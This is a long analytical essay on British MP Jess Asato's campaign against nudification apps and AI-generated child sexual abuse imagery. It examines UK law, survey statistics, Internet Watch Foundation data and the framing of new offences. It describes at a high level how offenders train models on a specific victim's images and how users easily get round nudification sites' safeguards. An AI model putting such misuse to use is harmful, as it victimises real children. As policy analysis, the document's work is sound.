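# Jess Asato on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery and protecting children online

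## Who is Jess Asato, and what did the law already forbid when the campaign began?

Jess Asato is a British Labour politician and the Member of Parliament for Lowestoft, on the Suffolk coast. Since late 2024 she has campaigned for the UK to ban nudification tools, which are apps, websites and features that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Her case is mainly about children. She argues that pupils use the tools on other pupils and that the result is child sexual abuse material. The strength of that case depends partly on how often this happens and partly on what the law already covered when she began. The law covered a great deal for images of children, but it covered less for images of adults than Asato told Parliament it did.

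### From charity work to Parliament

Asato came to the subject through policy work. She had been Head of Policy and Public Affairs at the children's charity Barnardo's, worked for the domestic abuse charity SafeLives, and was for a time acting director of Progress, a Labour-aligned group, according to the author's note to her Progress article *To Deliver on Targets of Halving VAWG in a Decade* (VAWG is violence against women and girls). She won Lowestoft on 4 July 2024 with 14,464 votes and a majority of 2,016, according to UK Parliament's *Jess Asato Elections won*, and made her maiden speech three weeks later. In December 2025 she became an adviser on violence against women and girls to the Department of Health and Social Care.

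Barnardo's had spent years pressing for age checks on pornography. In December 2021, it led a coalition that wrote to the Culture Secretary about the draft Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act 2023 (Barnardo's, 2021). The draft already included proposals for social media and sites built on users' uploads, but the coalition wanted a legal duty on commercial pornography sites as well. When the Bill reached the House of Lords, Barnardo's used a briefing for peers, *The Online Safety Bill*, to ask for one standard of age verification across pornography sites and social media. Thirteen other organisations joined the request, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK hotline that assesses reports of online child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed.

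The lobbying worked, though several groups can claim credit. *Online Safety Bill*, a Barnardo's briefing for MPs on the last round of amendments, credited lobbying by Barnardo's itself, the Centre to End All Sexual Exploitation (CEASE) and the Christian charity CARE. CARE (2023) described its own long campaign, in which it drafted amendments and worked with the other two to get them accepted. Asato later told MPs she was proud to have worked on the Act and to have pushed successfully for stronger age verification. It seems fair that she shared the credit with colleagues in the women's and children's sectors.

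### Phones, toys and app stores

Asato set out her general view of online safety in two speeches in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Both are on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In the speech of 26 November 2024, published there as *Online Safety*, she said that nearly a decade in organisations supporting vulnerable women and children had felt like "one step forward, two steps back". She said that technology kept outpacing the law, the police and the courts, and that children had become guinea pigs in a social experiment.

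She compared smartphones with toys, which must not contain harmful lead and must suit a child's age. No comparable rules apply to phones, she said, and she asked which psychologists, paediatricians or parents anyone had consulted. She blamed phones, and social media especially, for damage to children's mental health, sleep and learning, and cited evidence given to MPs that phones contribute to short-sightedness. She was also co-sponsoring fellow Labour MP Josh MacAlister's "safer phones" Bill. In the debate on that Bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Children (Digital Safety and Data Protection) Bill Debate*, she pressed for the Online Safety Act's age checks to start on the most robust terms.

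The comparison with toys only partly fits. An inspector can test a toy for lead before it goes on sale, and the toy doesn't change afterwards. But what a child encounters on a phone depends largely on what someone installs or opens after it is sold.

Asato's proposal about app stores deals with this better. In the second speech, on 26 February 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act*, she argued that age checks should extend to app stores so that children could not download unsuitable apps. The Act had left app stores out and given Ofcom, the communications regulator, two years to review them, but Asato wanted the review sooner. But checks at app stores would cover only some nudification tools, since others are websites that anyone can open in a browser.

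Asato was harder on the companies in her February speech than in her November one. "Self-regulation has clearly failed," she said. She argued that firms that profit from keeping children hooked have no incentive to look after them, and that the large platforms were retreating from user protection as the political mood changed. She was nearly as impatient with Ofcom. Its codes for dedicated pornography sites required "highly effective" age assurance but gave no clear, measurable definition, and she expected sites to exploit the vagueness.

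Early results were better than that. The checks took effect on 25 July 2025. *Online ‘strangulation porn’ set to be made illegal*, an article by the campaign group The Christian Institute, reports Ofcom's finding that UK visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in three months. The article also quotes a security researcher who saw apps for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jump to the top of the UK App Store as the checks began. Some of the missing visits therefore probably continued through foreign addresses. The visit count also doesn't show how many of the people who stopped were children.

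The government has since moved part of the way towards Asato's position on phones. In a Commons statement on 8 September 2026, the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections into phones and tablets to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). She promised a matching requirement for apps that children use. This is narrower than treating phones like toys, because it does nothing about sleep, eyesight or learning. Ministers will also reconsider whether they need the law if companies produce technical solutions first.

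### The pornography amendments

Asato has also tried to restrict pornography in which adult performers pretend to be children. In June 2025 she proposed four new clauses to the Crime and Policing Bill, a government bill on criminal justice. The clauses drew on a review of online pornography that Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, had carried out for the government. One would have banned pornography showing strangulation. Another would have made content that is illegal on DVD illegal online too, and Asato meant this to cover material that sexualises children. The other two would have applied the duty to deal with illegal content to every pornography site and required sites to verify the age and consent of everyone who appears on them.

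Bertin took up the cause in the Lords, and the government accepted much of it. *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*, a press release of 10 April 2026, announced offences covering pornography with adults role-playing as children, with up to five years in prison for publishing it and three for possessing it. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Wells (2026) reported in *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November* that the pornography offences would apply in England and Wales from 6 November 2026. Davies (2026) objects in *Labour’s ‘extreme’ porn ban is a threat to free speech* that the government is banning things because it finds them disgusting.

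Asato's reason is that this material leads some viewers on to images of real abuse. In April 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she cited two pieces of research from 2024 without naming them. She said that between 43% and 63% of people who had committed offences involving child sexual abuse material had begun by habitually watching "barely legal" content, which she called a "gateway to paedophilia".

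The figure supports less than that phrase suggests, because it measures how many offenders had watched the content, while a gateway claim depends on how many viewers go on to offend. Suppose 500 of 1,000 offenders began this way, and a million people watch the same content. Then one viewer in 2,000 became an offender, and nobody can tell whether watching raised the risk without knowing how common it is among people who never offend. Barnardo's had been more cautious in its briefing to peers, writing that "some excessive users" of pornography can spiral into viewing abuse material. The case for the offences does not depend on the percentage, because the government's stated reason for them was that the content risks normalising child abuse.

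### What the terms mean

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of anyone under 18 that UK law treats as criminal, whether it was photographed or made with AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* defines it by reference to two older statutes, the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. In its guidance for professionals, the IWF says the material is always illegal, however it is created. Pornography in which adults play children is not ordinarily CSAM, so it needed its own offence.

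A nude deepfake is a fake nude or sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI. Asato's Progress article uses the term a little more loosely, for AI-made sexual images that "often feature real people". The narrower sense is more useful here because a deepfake of a real person can be made from an ordinary photograph of them. A nudification tool is an app, website or feature that turns such a photograph into a nude deepfake.

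The two main categories overlap only partly. A nude deepfake of a 15-year-old is CSAM, but one of a 30-year-old falls under a different and much newer set of offences.

### The law on images of children

The main statute for England and Wales is the Protection of Children Act 1978. Section 1 makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph of a child, to distribute or show one, or to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it. In 1994 Parliament added "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer graphics or in any other way. A child is anyone under 18. The person in an artificial image may have no real age, so the test is the impression the image gives. If the predominant impression is of a child, the court must treat the image as showing one, even if some physical features are an adult's. The maximum sentence is ten years.

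Possession with no plan to share falls under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The Crown Prosecution Service explains both offences in its guidance, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. To prove possession, prosecutors must show that the person had custody or control of the images, so that they could access them, and knew the images were there.

Drawings, cartoons and obviously artificial pictures come under a third provision, section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it a crime to possess "prohibited images" of children. The CPS distinguishes these from photographic images by asking whether the image, if printed, would look like a photograph. This test has caused difficulty in practice. College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes an investigation in which the suspect's images failed the test because they looked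 like cartoons.

The line should matter less for nude deepfakes. The 1978 Act also treats any image derived from all or part of a photograph as a photograph, and nudification tools start with a photograph. On that wording, even a clumsy fake of a real child would fall within the Act.

In law, "making" an image covers more than creating it. Courts have held that a person makes an image by downloading it or by opening an email attachment that contains it, and CPS guidance extends this to receiving one over social media, even unasked and as part of a group. A pupil who creates a nude deepfake of a classmate commits an offence, and so may pupils who merely receive it in a group chat. Every prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which Crown Prosecutors can give, and this requirement can keep some of these children out of court. Still, Asato had grounds to complain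 in November 2024 that the country was setting up its children "to be criminalised" as well as harmed.

Asato asked the government about children using these apps. In January 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that sexual images of a child made with generative AI are illegal whether an adult or a child makes them (Parallel Parliament, *Intimate Image Abuse*, 2025). Scotland has its own statute, and the Home Office guidance *Criminal investigations indecent and obscene material* refers officers there to section 52 of the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982.

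### Images of adults, and an error in the November speech

The law gave adults much less protection. The Online Safety Act made it an offence to share a nude deepfake of an adult without consent, or to threaten to share one. In November 2024 the government also made this a "priority offence". According to Clark's answer, that status requires online services covered by the Act to tackle such images proactively.

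No offence specifically covered the tools used to make these images, whether of adults or of children. In the Progress article, Asato described the tools as "legal, cheap, and easy to use", and her campaign set out to close that gap in the law. Ministers later included offences covering both AI models and nudification tools in the Crime and Policing Bill.

Asato told MPs on 26 November 2024 that "creating and sharing nude deepfakes of children or non-consenting adults is illegal". This was correct for children but wrong for adults, because only sharing such images of adults was illegal. Clark said in an answer seven weeks later that the government was still bringing forward a ban on creating them.

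The ban eventually came through a different bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 138 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. Asking someone else to create one is a separate offence, even if no image results and wherever the other person is. A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence. Only magistrates' courts try these offences, and the maximum prison term is six months, or 51 weeks once a pending change to sentencing law takes effect. Neither offence covers possessing such an image.

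The section did not take effect when the Act passed. In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice said only that it would do so "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025). *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) set the date as 6 February 2026. Alex Davies-Jones, the minister who signed the regulations, told the chair of the Commons Justice Committee in a letter that the new offences would sit alongside the existing ones on sharing and threatening to share intimate images (Davies-Jones, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, 2026).

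The error seems to have come from condensing the law. Asato's Progress article, written the same year, correctly treats sharing as the offence for images of adults, and creating, sharing and possessing as offences for images of children. The error didn't help her argument, because it made the law sound stricter than it was. For more than fourteen months after the speech, someone in England and Wales could run a colleague's photograph through a nudification tool and keep the result without committing any intimate-image offence.

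## Why does Asato say nudification tools must be banned to protect schoolchildren?

Asato argues that it makes no sense to outlaw nude deepfakes of children while the tools used to make them remain legal. She made this argument in her Westminster Hall speech of November 2024, recorded in Hansard, and more fully in her Progress article. She repeated it in July 2025 in LabourList's *Nudification apps facilitate digital sexual assault*. The three versions differ little.

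### The argument

Asato compares nudification tools to zombie knives, which are large serrated blades designed to look menacing. "We would not ban the possession of zombie knives without banning their sale," she told MPs, and in Progress she said the loophole had to be closed.

She says that leaving the tools on sale harms both the children whose photographs are run through them and the classmates who become offenders by making the pictures. The harm falls mostly on girls, she adds, since 99% of the images show women and girls and many of the tools do not work on boys. A ban would therefore help the government meet its target of halving violence against women and girls within a decade.

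By July 2025 Asato was also blaming social media advertising, which she said was encouraging young people to download the apps. She had become blunter about the apps themselves, saying, "There is no justification for the existence of these apps." This claim extends her case for a ban to adults, because if the tools had a respectable adult use, Parliament could settle for keeping children away from them. She also cites polling in which most teenagers and parents want a ban for everyone.

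### Half a million children

Most of Asato's numbers come from *The new face of digital abuse*, a study by Internet Matters, a UK non-profit that works on children's online safety. Internet Matters published the study on 22 October 2024 together with its own call for a ban. In June 2024, the polling company Opinium surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17 and 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. It put some questions only to children aged 13 and over. The study also draws on focus groups held with 15- to 17-year-olds in August 2023.

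Asato told MPs that more than half a million children "already have experience" of nude deepfakes. The number comes from an Internet Matters estimate of 529,632, scaled up from the 13% of 13- to 17-year-olds who reported any experience of one. Half a million is a fair round number for what the survey measured, but the sample is too small to support such an exact count. If Opinium spread its sample evenly across the ages, about 555 of the children surveyed were teenagers, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 410,000 to 640,000.

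But "experience" includes having come across a nude deepfake online, having sent or received one, having used a "declothing" app (the survey's term), or knowing someone who had used such an app. Meadows (2024), in the Internet Matters article *Parents and children say*, confirms that coming across a nude deepfake on a website is enough. None of these answers shows that the teenager was a victim. A boy who once saw a fake of a film star counts, but a girl whose classmates secretly made a fake of her does not, unless she also meets one of the conditions.

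Boys were twice as likely as girls to report an experience (18% against 9%), though girls would almost certainly outnumber boys in a count of victims. The widest gap was in having come across a nude deepfake online (10% of boys against 2% of girls). In the focus groups, some boys had seen fakes of celebrities, but nobody said they had made or viewed one of a child. Asato describes the finding accurately, writing in LabourList that children had "come into contact with" such images. In the speech, though, she gave the figure in the same sentence as a warning about schools, and the survey doesn't establish how many of these encounters were connected to school.

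The 55% figure comes from an Opinium survey that asked teenagers whether having a nude deepfake of themselves created and shared would be worse than having a real nude image shared. Another 12% disagreed and 33% were unsure. Asato wrote correctly in Progress that majorities of both sexes agreed, though the majority was narrow among boys (51%, compared with about 60% of girls). The teenagers reasoned that someone who takes a nude picture of themselves at least knows it exists, while the subject of a fake may never find out who made it, or may find that family and teachers believe it is real. Most of them were imagining the situation, so the figure is better evidence of what teenagers fear than of how much harm each kind of image does.

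The poll shows that families strongly dislike nudification tools, but respondents didn't have to choose between a total ban and an age limit, which is the choice Asato's argument depends on. While 84% of teenagers and 80% of parents agreed that "declothing apps and websites should be banned for everyone", 81% of teenagers and 82% of parents also agreed that the tools should be restricted to people aged 18 and over. At least 65% of teenagers must have agreed with both statements.

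### Where the 99% comes from

The claim that 99% of nude deepfakes show women and girls comes from a 2023 report by Security Hero, a company that advises people on identity fraud. Euronews (2023) reported that Security Hero's analysts studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites. FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking service, checked the figure after members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted it, and concluded that the evidence supported them. It also pointed to a similar 2019 report by the company now called Sensity, in which every pornographic deepfake examined featured women.

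Both companies searched deepfake sites and forums, and some of the largest pornography sites. The 99% figure therefore describes published videos, in places where the audience mostly wanted famous women. On the dedicated sites in the 2019 study, 99% of the abuse targeted female entertainers. Neither company examined group chats, where a pupil's fake of a classmate is more likely to be passed around as a still picture, or the photographs that people upload to nudification tools. Asato applied a finding about published videos to all the images people make when she told MPs that "99% of the images created" are of women and girls.

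Asato is very probably right that girls are targeted more than boys. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments across the EU and found deepfake pornography depicting or associated with 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500). These are adults in public life, so the ratio may differ among schoolchildren, but a skew this large is unlikely to disappear. Asato's other point, that the tools often fail on boys, rests on older evidence. Internet Matters took it from a 2021 Law Commission consultation paper, and image models have improved enormously since. If the tools now work equally well on boys, boys no longer have that protection.

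### What has happened in schools

There are documented cases of pupils using AI to make sexual images of girls. In 2024, The Times' *Private schoolboys made indecent images of female pupils with AI* reported that two boys at a co-educational day school had admitted their part in making sexual fakes of teenage girls. Police were separately investigating claims that someone had taken pictures from the social media accounts of pupils at a girls' school and turned them into nudes. That inquiry also involved a nearby boys' school, and possibly girls at a third school.

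Combi (2026), in *How AI deepfakes are humiliating teachers and pupils in British schools*, collected accounts from pupils, parents and staff, and changed some of the names. A 15-year-old girl in foster care described going back to class with the boys who had made a fake video of her, once their three-day suspension ended. A father said that his 12-year-old son had refused to return to school after bullies did the same to him. These accounts show what victims have to live with when the offender is in the same classroom, though they are too few to show how common such cases are.

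Surveys of school staff come closer to measuring prevalence. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* reports a Teacher Tapp poll of teachers. Among secondary teachers, 23% knew of a pupil at their school who had made a sexual AI image or video of another pupil, and 19% said it had circulated among other classmates. Among primary teachers, 3% knew of a pupil who had made one. This is the best UK evidence for Asato's claim about schools, because it concerns pupils targeting pupils. It can't be used to count victims, because if one incident becomes known throughout a school with 80 teachers, all 80 can truthfully report it.

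A survey of headteachers produced a higher figure, but it is less informative because it can include incidents that involved neither AI nor nudity. Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*, reported that 49% of 500 UK heads had dealt with a pupil's image being misused, manipulated or used in a blackmail attempt. The research company Censuswide carried out the fieldwork in June 2026, according to Aidos Protects' *In Plain Sight* (2026). Aidos, which published the results, sells software that disguises pupils' faces in school photographs, so it has a commercial interest in heads being worried.

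The UK lacks a survey that asks children whether anyone has done this to them. A study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol asked children in 11 countries, and according to a UNICEF statement, at least 1.2 million disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. A similar rate in Britain would mean about one victim in a typical class and would give Asato a much stronger number than the one she uses, but rates varied between the countries, so nobody can assume that Britain's is similar.

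In October 2025, Asato asked the Home Office for its assessment of how nudification apps affect boys and girls under 18. The minister, Jess Phillips, replied that offenders use AI images to groom and blackmail children, and that the government was "actively considering" action on the apps (Parallel Parliament). Her reply did not include an estimate of how many children were affected.

### The Children's Commissioner

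Asato's most prominent ally has been Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England. Her report *One day this could happen to me*, published on 28 April 2025, drew on focus groups with young people. It repeats the 99% figure without adding independent evidence for it, but it also shows how the tools affect children who have not been targeted. Girls told de Souza that they now avoid posting pictures or taking part online in case someone uses a tool on them, according to Biometric Update's *UK Children's Commissioner calls for ban on 'nudify' AI apps*.

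Even an accurate count of victims would miss this harm, because a girl who takes down her photographs has lost something even if no fake of her exists. Focus groups can't show how many girls have done so, but the finding is consistent with the fear expressed in the Internet Matters answers. It also gives a reason to act on the tools as well as the images, since punishing the person who makes an image does little for a girl who is afraid that any of her classmates could make one.

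De Souza asked for a ban on apps built for nudification. She also wanted generative AI developers to be legally required to check their products for nudifying risks, children to have an effective way to get fakes removed, and this abuse to be recognised as violence against women and girls. The government replied that it already planned offences for AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse material, according to the BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children*. That fell short of what she and Asato wanted, because a supplier can say its tool is designed for pictures of adults.

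### Does the knife comparison work?

The zombie knife comparison works well as a point about consistency, since it is odd to punish people for having something but let shops sell it. It is less exact for nude deepfakes, because the knife itself is both sold and illegal to own, while the supplier of a nudification tool sells the means of making an illegal image. Biometric Update explains de Souza's view with a closer comparison, outlawing methamphetamine while allowing the laboratories. In that version, the argument depends on whether the equipment also makes anything lawful.

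Nudification tools have no legitimate use on images of children. As de Souza writes in the foreword, "There is no good reason for tools that create naked images of children." A legitimate use is harder to rule out for images of adults, because someone can use a tool on their own photograph, or on a partner's with the partner's agreement. The newer offence of creating an intimate image applies only where consent is missing, and Internet Matters acknowledged in its study that consensual use was legal. Asato says that the apps have no justification, but she does not discuss consensual use in the speech or in either article.

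A better argument available to her is that nobody can reliably allow these tools for images of adults while preventing their use on children. Internet Matters found that most nudification sites prohibit images of children in their terms and conditions, and that users often get round the safeguards easily. An age limit would not solve this, because it checks the age of the user, not of the person in the photograph. A 40-year-old man could pass the check and upload a picture of a 15-year-old. Banning tools that only nudify would also end their consensual use as a novelty, but that loss seems small compared with the risk to children. This reasoning is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, which are built for many uses, because a ban would also remove a great many harmless ones.

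### Would a ban spare children prosecution?

Asato is right that children who use these tools on classmates are breaking the law. Clare McGlynn, a professor at Durham University, says in AOL's *Children creating AI nudes and sharing them with friends* that a boy who uses such an app to create a nude commits an offence even if the picture is of himself.

The police have often resolved such cases without going to court. The two boys in the Times case received community resolutions, which are informal settlements rather than convictions, and the force said it used them for young people, especially for a first offence. Combi also describes prosecutions as rare. But children can't count on avoiding prosecution. According to Internet Matters' summary of the policing guidelines, officers typically avoid it where a young person's sexting was not abusive or persistent and there was no exploitation,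 profit motive or malicious intent. Those conditions cover two teenagers who swap pictures willingly, but not a boy who makes a fake image of a classmate to humiliate her.

A ban on supply would leave all of this law in place. It would make the tools harder to find, so fewer pupils would use one on impulse. That could be a considerable benefit, given that an app now takes seconds to use and costs a few pounds. A pupil who still found a tool, perhaps on a foreign site, would be committing the same offence as before. Removing that offence would be undesirable, because the girl in the picture needs the law's protection whatever the age of the person who made it.

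Teaching could reach some of the pupils a ban would miss. In the Internet Matters survey, only 6% of teenagers had learned about nude deepfakes at school, so some who used a tool may not have known it was a crime. Schools Week reports that new guidance requires schools to teach the dangers of AI from September 2026, and to treat sexual AI images of children as a safeguarding matter, as they already do with real photographs.

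## What do the Internet Watch Foundation's findings add to Asato's case?

Asato makes little direct use of the IWF. She doesn't name it in her two Westminster Hall speeches on online safety or in her LabourList article. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Asato*, an online archive, lists 20 questions she submitted in the first two days of June 2026. Several concern intimate image abuse, but none mentions the IWF. Ministers have cited it more readily. In Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026), a record of a Commons debate, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, quotes its findings on the Grok episode of January 2026.

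One of Asato's figures almost certainly comes from the IWF, though she gave no source for it. In LabourList in July 2025, she wrote of "a 400% rise in the first half of this year" in nude deepfakes. On 11 July, the IWF (2025) had announced that its analysts found AI-generated CSAM on 210 webpages between January and June 2025, up 400% from 42 in the same months of 2024.

Asato's wording goes beyond this finding. The IWF counted pages of child abuse material, whereas nude deepfakes include fakes of adults. It also compared one half-year with another, so the increase took a year, not six months.

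### Four rises of 400%

Asato and Internet Matters have between them published four rises of about 400%, and they come from at least three different counts.

| Where it appears | What rose | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asato in LabourList, July 2025 | Webpages containing AI-generated CSAM | First half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | IWF (not named) |
| Asato's speech of February 2025, in Parallel Parliament | Helpline cases involving deepfakes | None given | Revenge Porn Helpline |
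| Internet Matters, October 2024 | Sexual deepfakes online | 2022 to 2023 | Control AI, a campaign group |
| Meadows, November 2024 | Sexual deepfakes online | "Last year" | None given |

The Revenge Porn Helpline figure has the weakest connection to schoolchildren, because the helpline serves adults. It probably also describes the slowest growth. In January 2025 the government said that deepfake abuse recorded by the helpline had risen by more than 400% since 2017. If Asato was using that figure, the fivefold increase took about seven years, or roughly 26% a year.

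Internet Matters attributed the 400% figure to "one study" and cited the Control AI document in a footnote. It cited the same document for the 99% figure, which came from Security Hero, so the 400% figure may have come from that company too. A month later Meadows, writing for Internet Matters, changed "between 2022 and 2023" to "last year" and dropped the source. Anyone who used the sentence in 2025 would have taken "last year" to mean 2024.

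These figures can't be used to confirm one another, and none of them is a count of fakes of British pupils. The IWF's figure is the best documented, but the work behind it started from only 42 pages.

### How the IWF counts

IWF analysts check webpages that the public reports or that they find themselves, and decide whether each contains CSAM. In 2023 the IWF assessed more than 390,000 reports of all kinds and confirmed CSAM on more than 275,000 webpages. *Tackling image based abuse*, an IWF briefing for MPs, says each page held hundreds, if not thousands, of images. The number of pages is therefore a poor guide to the number of images, and neither number shows how many children are in them.

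The measured growth in AI material depends heavily on whether one counts reports or individual images and videos. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 491 reports for 2025, up 154% from 193 in 2024. But the number of criminal images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

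Still images in the IWF's data fell from about 7,000 in 2024, a figure implied by its totals, to 4,586 in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF suggests that people who had been making stills moved to video once capable video models became free to download.

The totals also depend on where analysts look, as the IWF acknowledges. In autumn 2023 it studied a single forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach. Users had uploaded more than 20,000 AI images there in a month. Analysts selected about 11,000 to assess and found nearly 3,000 of them illegal, according to the IWF's *Briefing from the Internet Watch Foundation* (2024). One month on one forum produced about two-thirds as many illegal images as the IWF recorded in all of 2025. If its analysts had spent longer on forums like that one, the 2025 total might have been far higher even if offenders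 had done nothing differently.

Internet Matters misread this study. It reported that the IWF had found 11,108 images of AI-generated CSAM on the forum, but that was the number selected for assessment, nearly four times the number the IWF found.

### What the web totals show

Ministers and the press have most often used a comparison from November 2025. The IWF (2025) counted 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Its later figure for the whole of 2024 was 193, lower than its earlier figure for ten months of that year, so it must have revised the count or narrowed what it included. Comparisons within a single release are therefore safer than comparisons between releases.

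Girls appeared in 94% of the illegal AI images in the November data. The share of material in the most serious legal category rose from 41% to 56%, and images of children under two rose from 5 to 92. That last increase is alarming, but very few people may be responsible for it, since IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child.

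In the first half of 2026, the newest period with figures, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as CSAM. That was 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The count excludes video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). Comparing with 2025 therefore makes the increase look larger, because stills gave way to video that year. The increase is smaller when compared with 2024 but still large, since the IWF found nearly as many stills in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

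The IWF's analysts recorded girls in 97% of AI-generated CSAM images in 2025. Unlike the 99% figure, this one concerns children, so it gives Asato evidence about girls. Analysts also say much of the material now looks like ordinary photography, which shows that the problem extends beyond crude fakes passed around a classroom.

The web totals are, however, poor evidence about British schools. The IWF looks for material worldwide, and its headline figures don't separate pictures made with nudification tools from other AI imagery. The children in the images also tend to be younger than the pupils in most reported school cases. The largest group in 2025, at 44%, appeared to be aged 7 to 10. AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 child abuse images the IWF acted on that year, so a ban on AI tools would leave nearly all of the material it deals with unaffected.

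### Models trained on real victims

An AI image of abuse can harm a real victim even if no abuse took place in front of a camera. IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025) reports the evidence that its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, gave on 27 March 2025 to the MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill. He told them that offenders collect pictures of a particular victim and train a model on them to generate more pictures of the same person. In one instance the IWF found 128 models, each trained on a specific victim.

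Some of these people were abused many years ago. Sexton said they are now survivors and strangers are still making new images of them, "so it is not a victimless crime". This seems plainly right, because the survivor is a real and recognisable person, and the harm doesn't depend on whether the new scene ever happened.

The IWF also argues that synthetic material can make viewers more likely to abuse children in person. The case against the images is strong enough without this claim, which may be true but, like Asato's claim about "barely legal" pornography, needs evidence about what viewing causes.

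Sexton's evidence concerned specialised models that circulate among offenders. A ban on nudification tools would not cover those models, but the image-generator offence in the same Bill targeted them. His reasoning about harm still applies to Asato's subject, because a nude deepfake of a pupil always begins with a photograph of a real child.

IWF chief executive Kerry Smith also drew a more direct connection in *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025), saying analysts see images from nudification apps "being harvested in some of the darkest corners of the internet". If so, a picture that a boy makes to amuse his friends can end up in an abuser's collection. Smith did not say how often this happens. She shared Asato's view of the apps, saying they "have no reason to exist as a product".

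### What young people report

The IWF's most useful evidence for Asato comes from a much smaller set of figures, those from Report Remove, a service it has run with Childline, the children's counselling line, since June 2021. Anyone under 18 in the UK can use it, without giving their name, to send in a sexual image of themselves that has spread or might spread online. If the image meets the legal test for CSAM, the IWF tries to have any published versions taken down and creates a digital fingerprint of the image that technology companies use to block copies.

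Since 2025 the service has let young people say whether they think an image is fake. Between January and September that year, the IWF confirmed that 846 reports contained CSAM, and in 161 of them (19%) the young person said that someone had altered some or all of the imagery. The full-year share was also 19% (221 of 1,175 confirmed reports).

IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 268 confirmed reports involving suspected fakes in the first six months of 2026, more than twice the 2025 rate. The total including reports that did not meet the legal test was 420, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

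These reports are more direct evidence about schoolchildren than the web totals are, because each one should come from a young person in the UK who has found, or fears, that a sexual picture of them is circulating. An AI image on a foreign website may show a British pupil, a survivor whose pictures have circulated for decades, or nobody in particular. Unlike the Internet Matters estimate, Report Remove counts only children who say it happened to them.

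The numbers are small, but many victims must be missing from them. Girls can't report fakes they don't know about, and many who do know will never have heard of the service or will be too ashamed to use it.

The rise is harder to interpret. The IWF confirms that an image is illegal, but the young person judges whether it is fake, and "faked" covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Some may also call a real picture fake out of embarrassment. The police and schools have been directing children to the service, and IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* says this probably contributed to a 66% increase in reports of all kinds in 2025. Some of the rise in suspected fakes may therefore reflect greater use of Report Remove.

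The IWF's findings also complicate Asato's account of who the victims are. Boys use Report Remove more than girls, and 79% of the criminal images that young people sent in during 2025 showed boys. The main reason appears to be sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays. The IWF found signs of it in 34% of confirmed reports in 2025, and boys made 98% of those. By October 2026, the year's sextortion reports had passed the 2025 total, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

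The IWF has not published a breakdown of the suspected fakes by sex, so girls may make up a larger share of them than of the reports as a whole. Its figures also don't separate fakes made by classmates from those made by blackmailers, so they can't establish Asato's central claim, that pupils are making fakes of other pupils. The Teacher Tapp poll is still better evidence for that claim.

But the sextortion cases give her another reason for a ban, which she has made little use of. Blackmailers used to need a boy to send them a real picture, so he could protect himself by refusing. The IWF's analysts say offenders can now fake one of a boy who has never shared anything sexual, and that nudification tools make this easy.

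## How should offences against AI models and tools be framed?

To ban nudification tools, Parliament had to define them, which is difficult because a model that can touch up a holiday photograph can often also produce a fake nude. The UK now has two offences. The image-generator offence, announced by the government in February 2025, covers AI models made or adapted to create CSAM. The nudification offence, announced in December 2025, covers tools that make fake intimate images, and is the one Asato campaigned for. Weeks after the second announcement, people used the chatbot Grok to do serious harm, although it was built for other purposes.

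### Models made for abuse

In a November 2025 debate republished by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister handling the Bill in the Lords, explained why the image-generator offence was needed. He said that AI-made CSAM was already illegal, but the specially tuned models that offenders used to make it were not.

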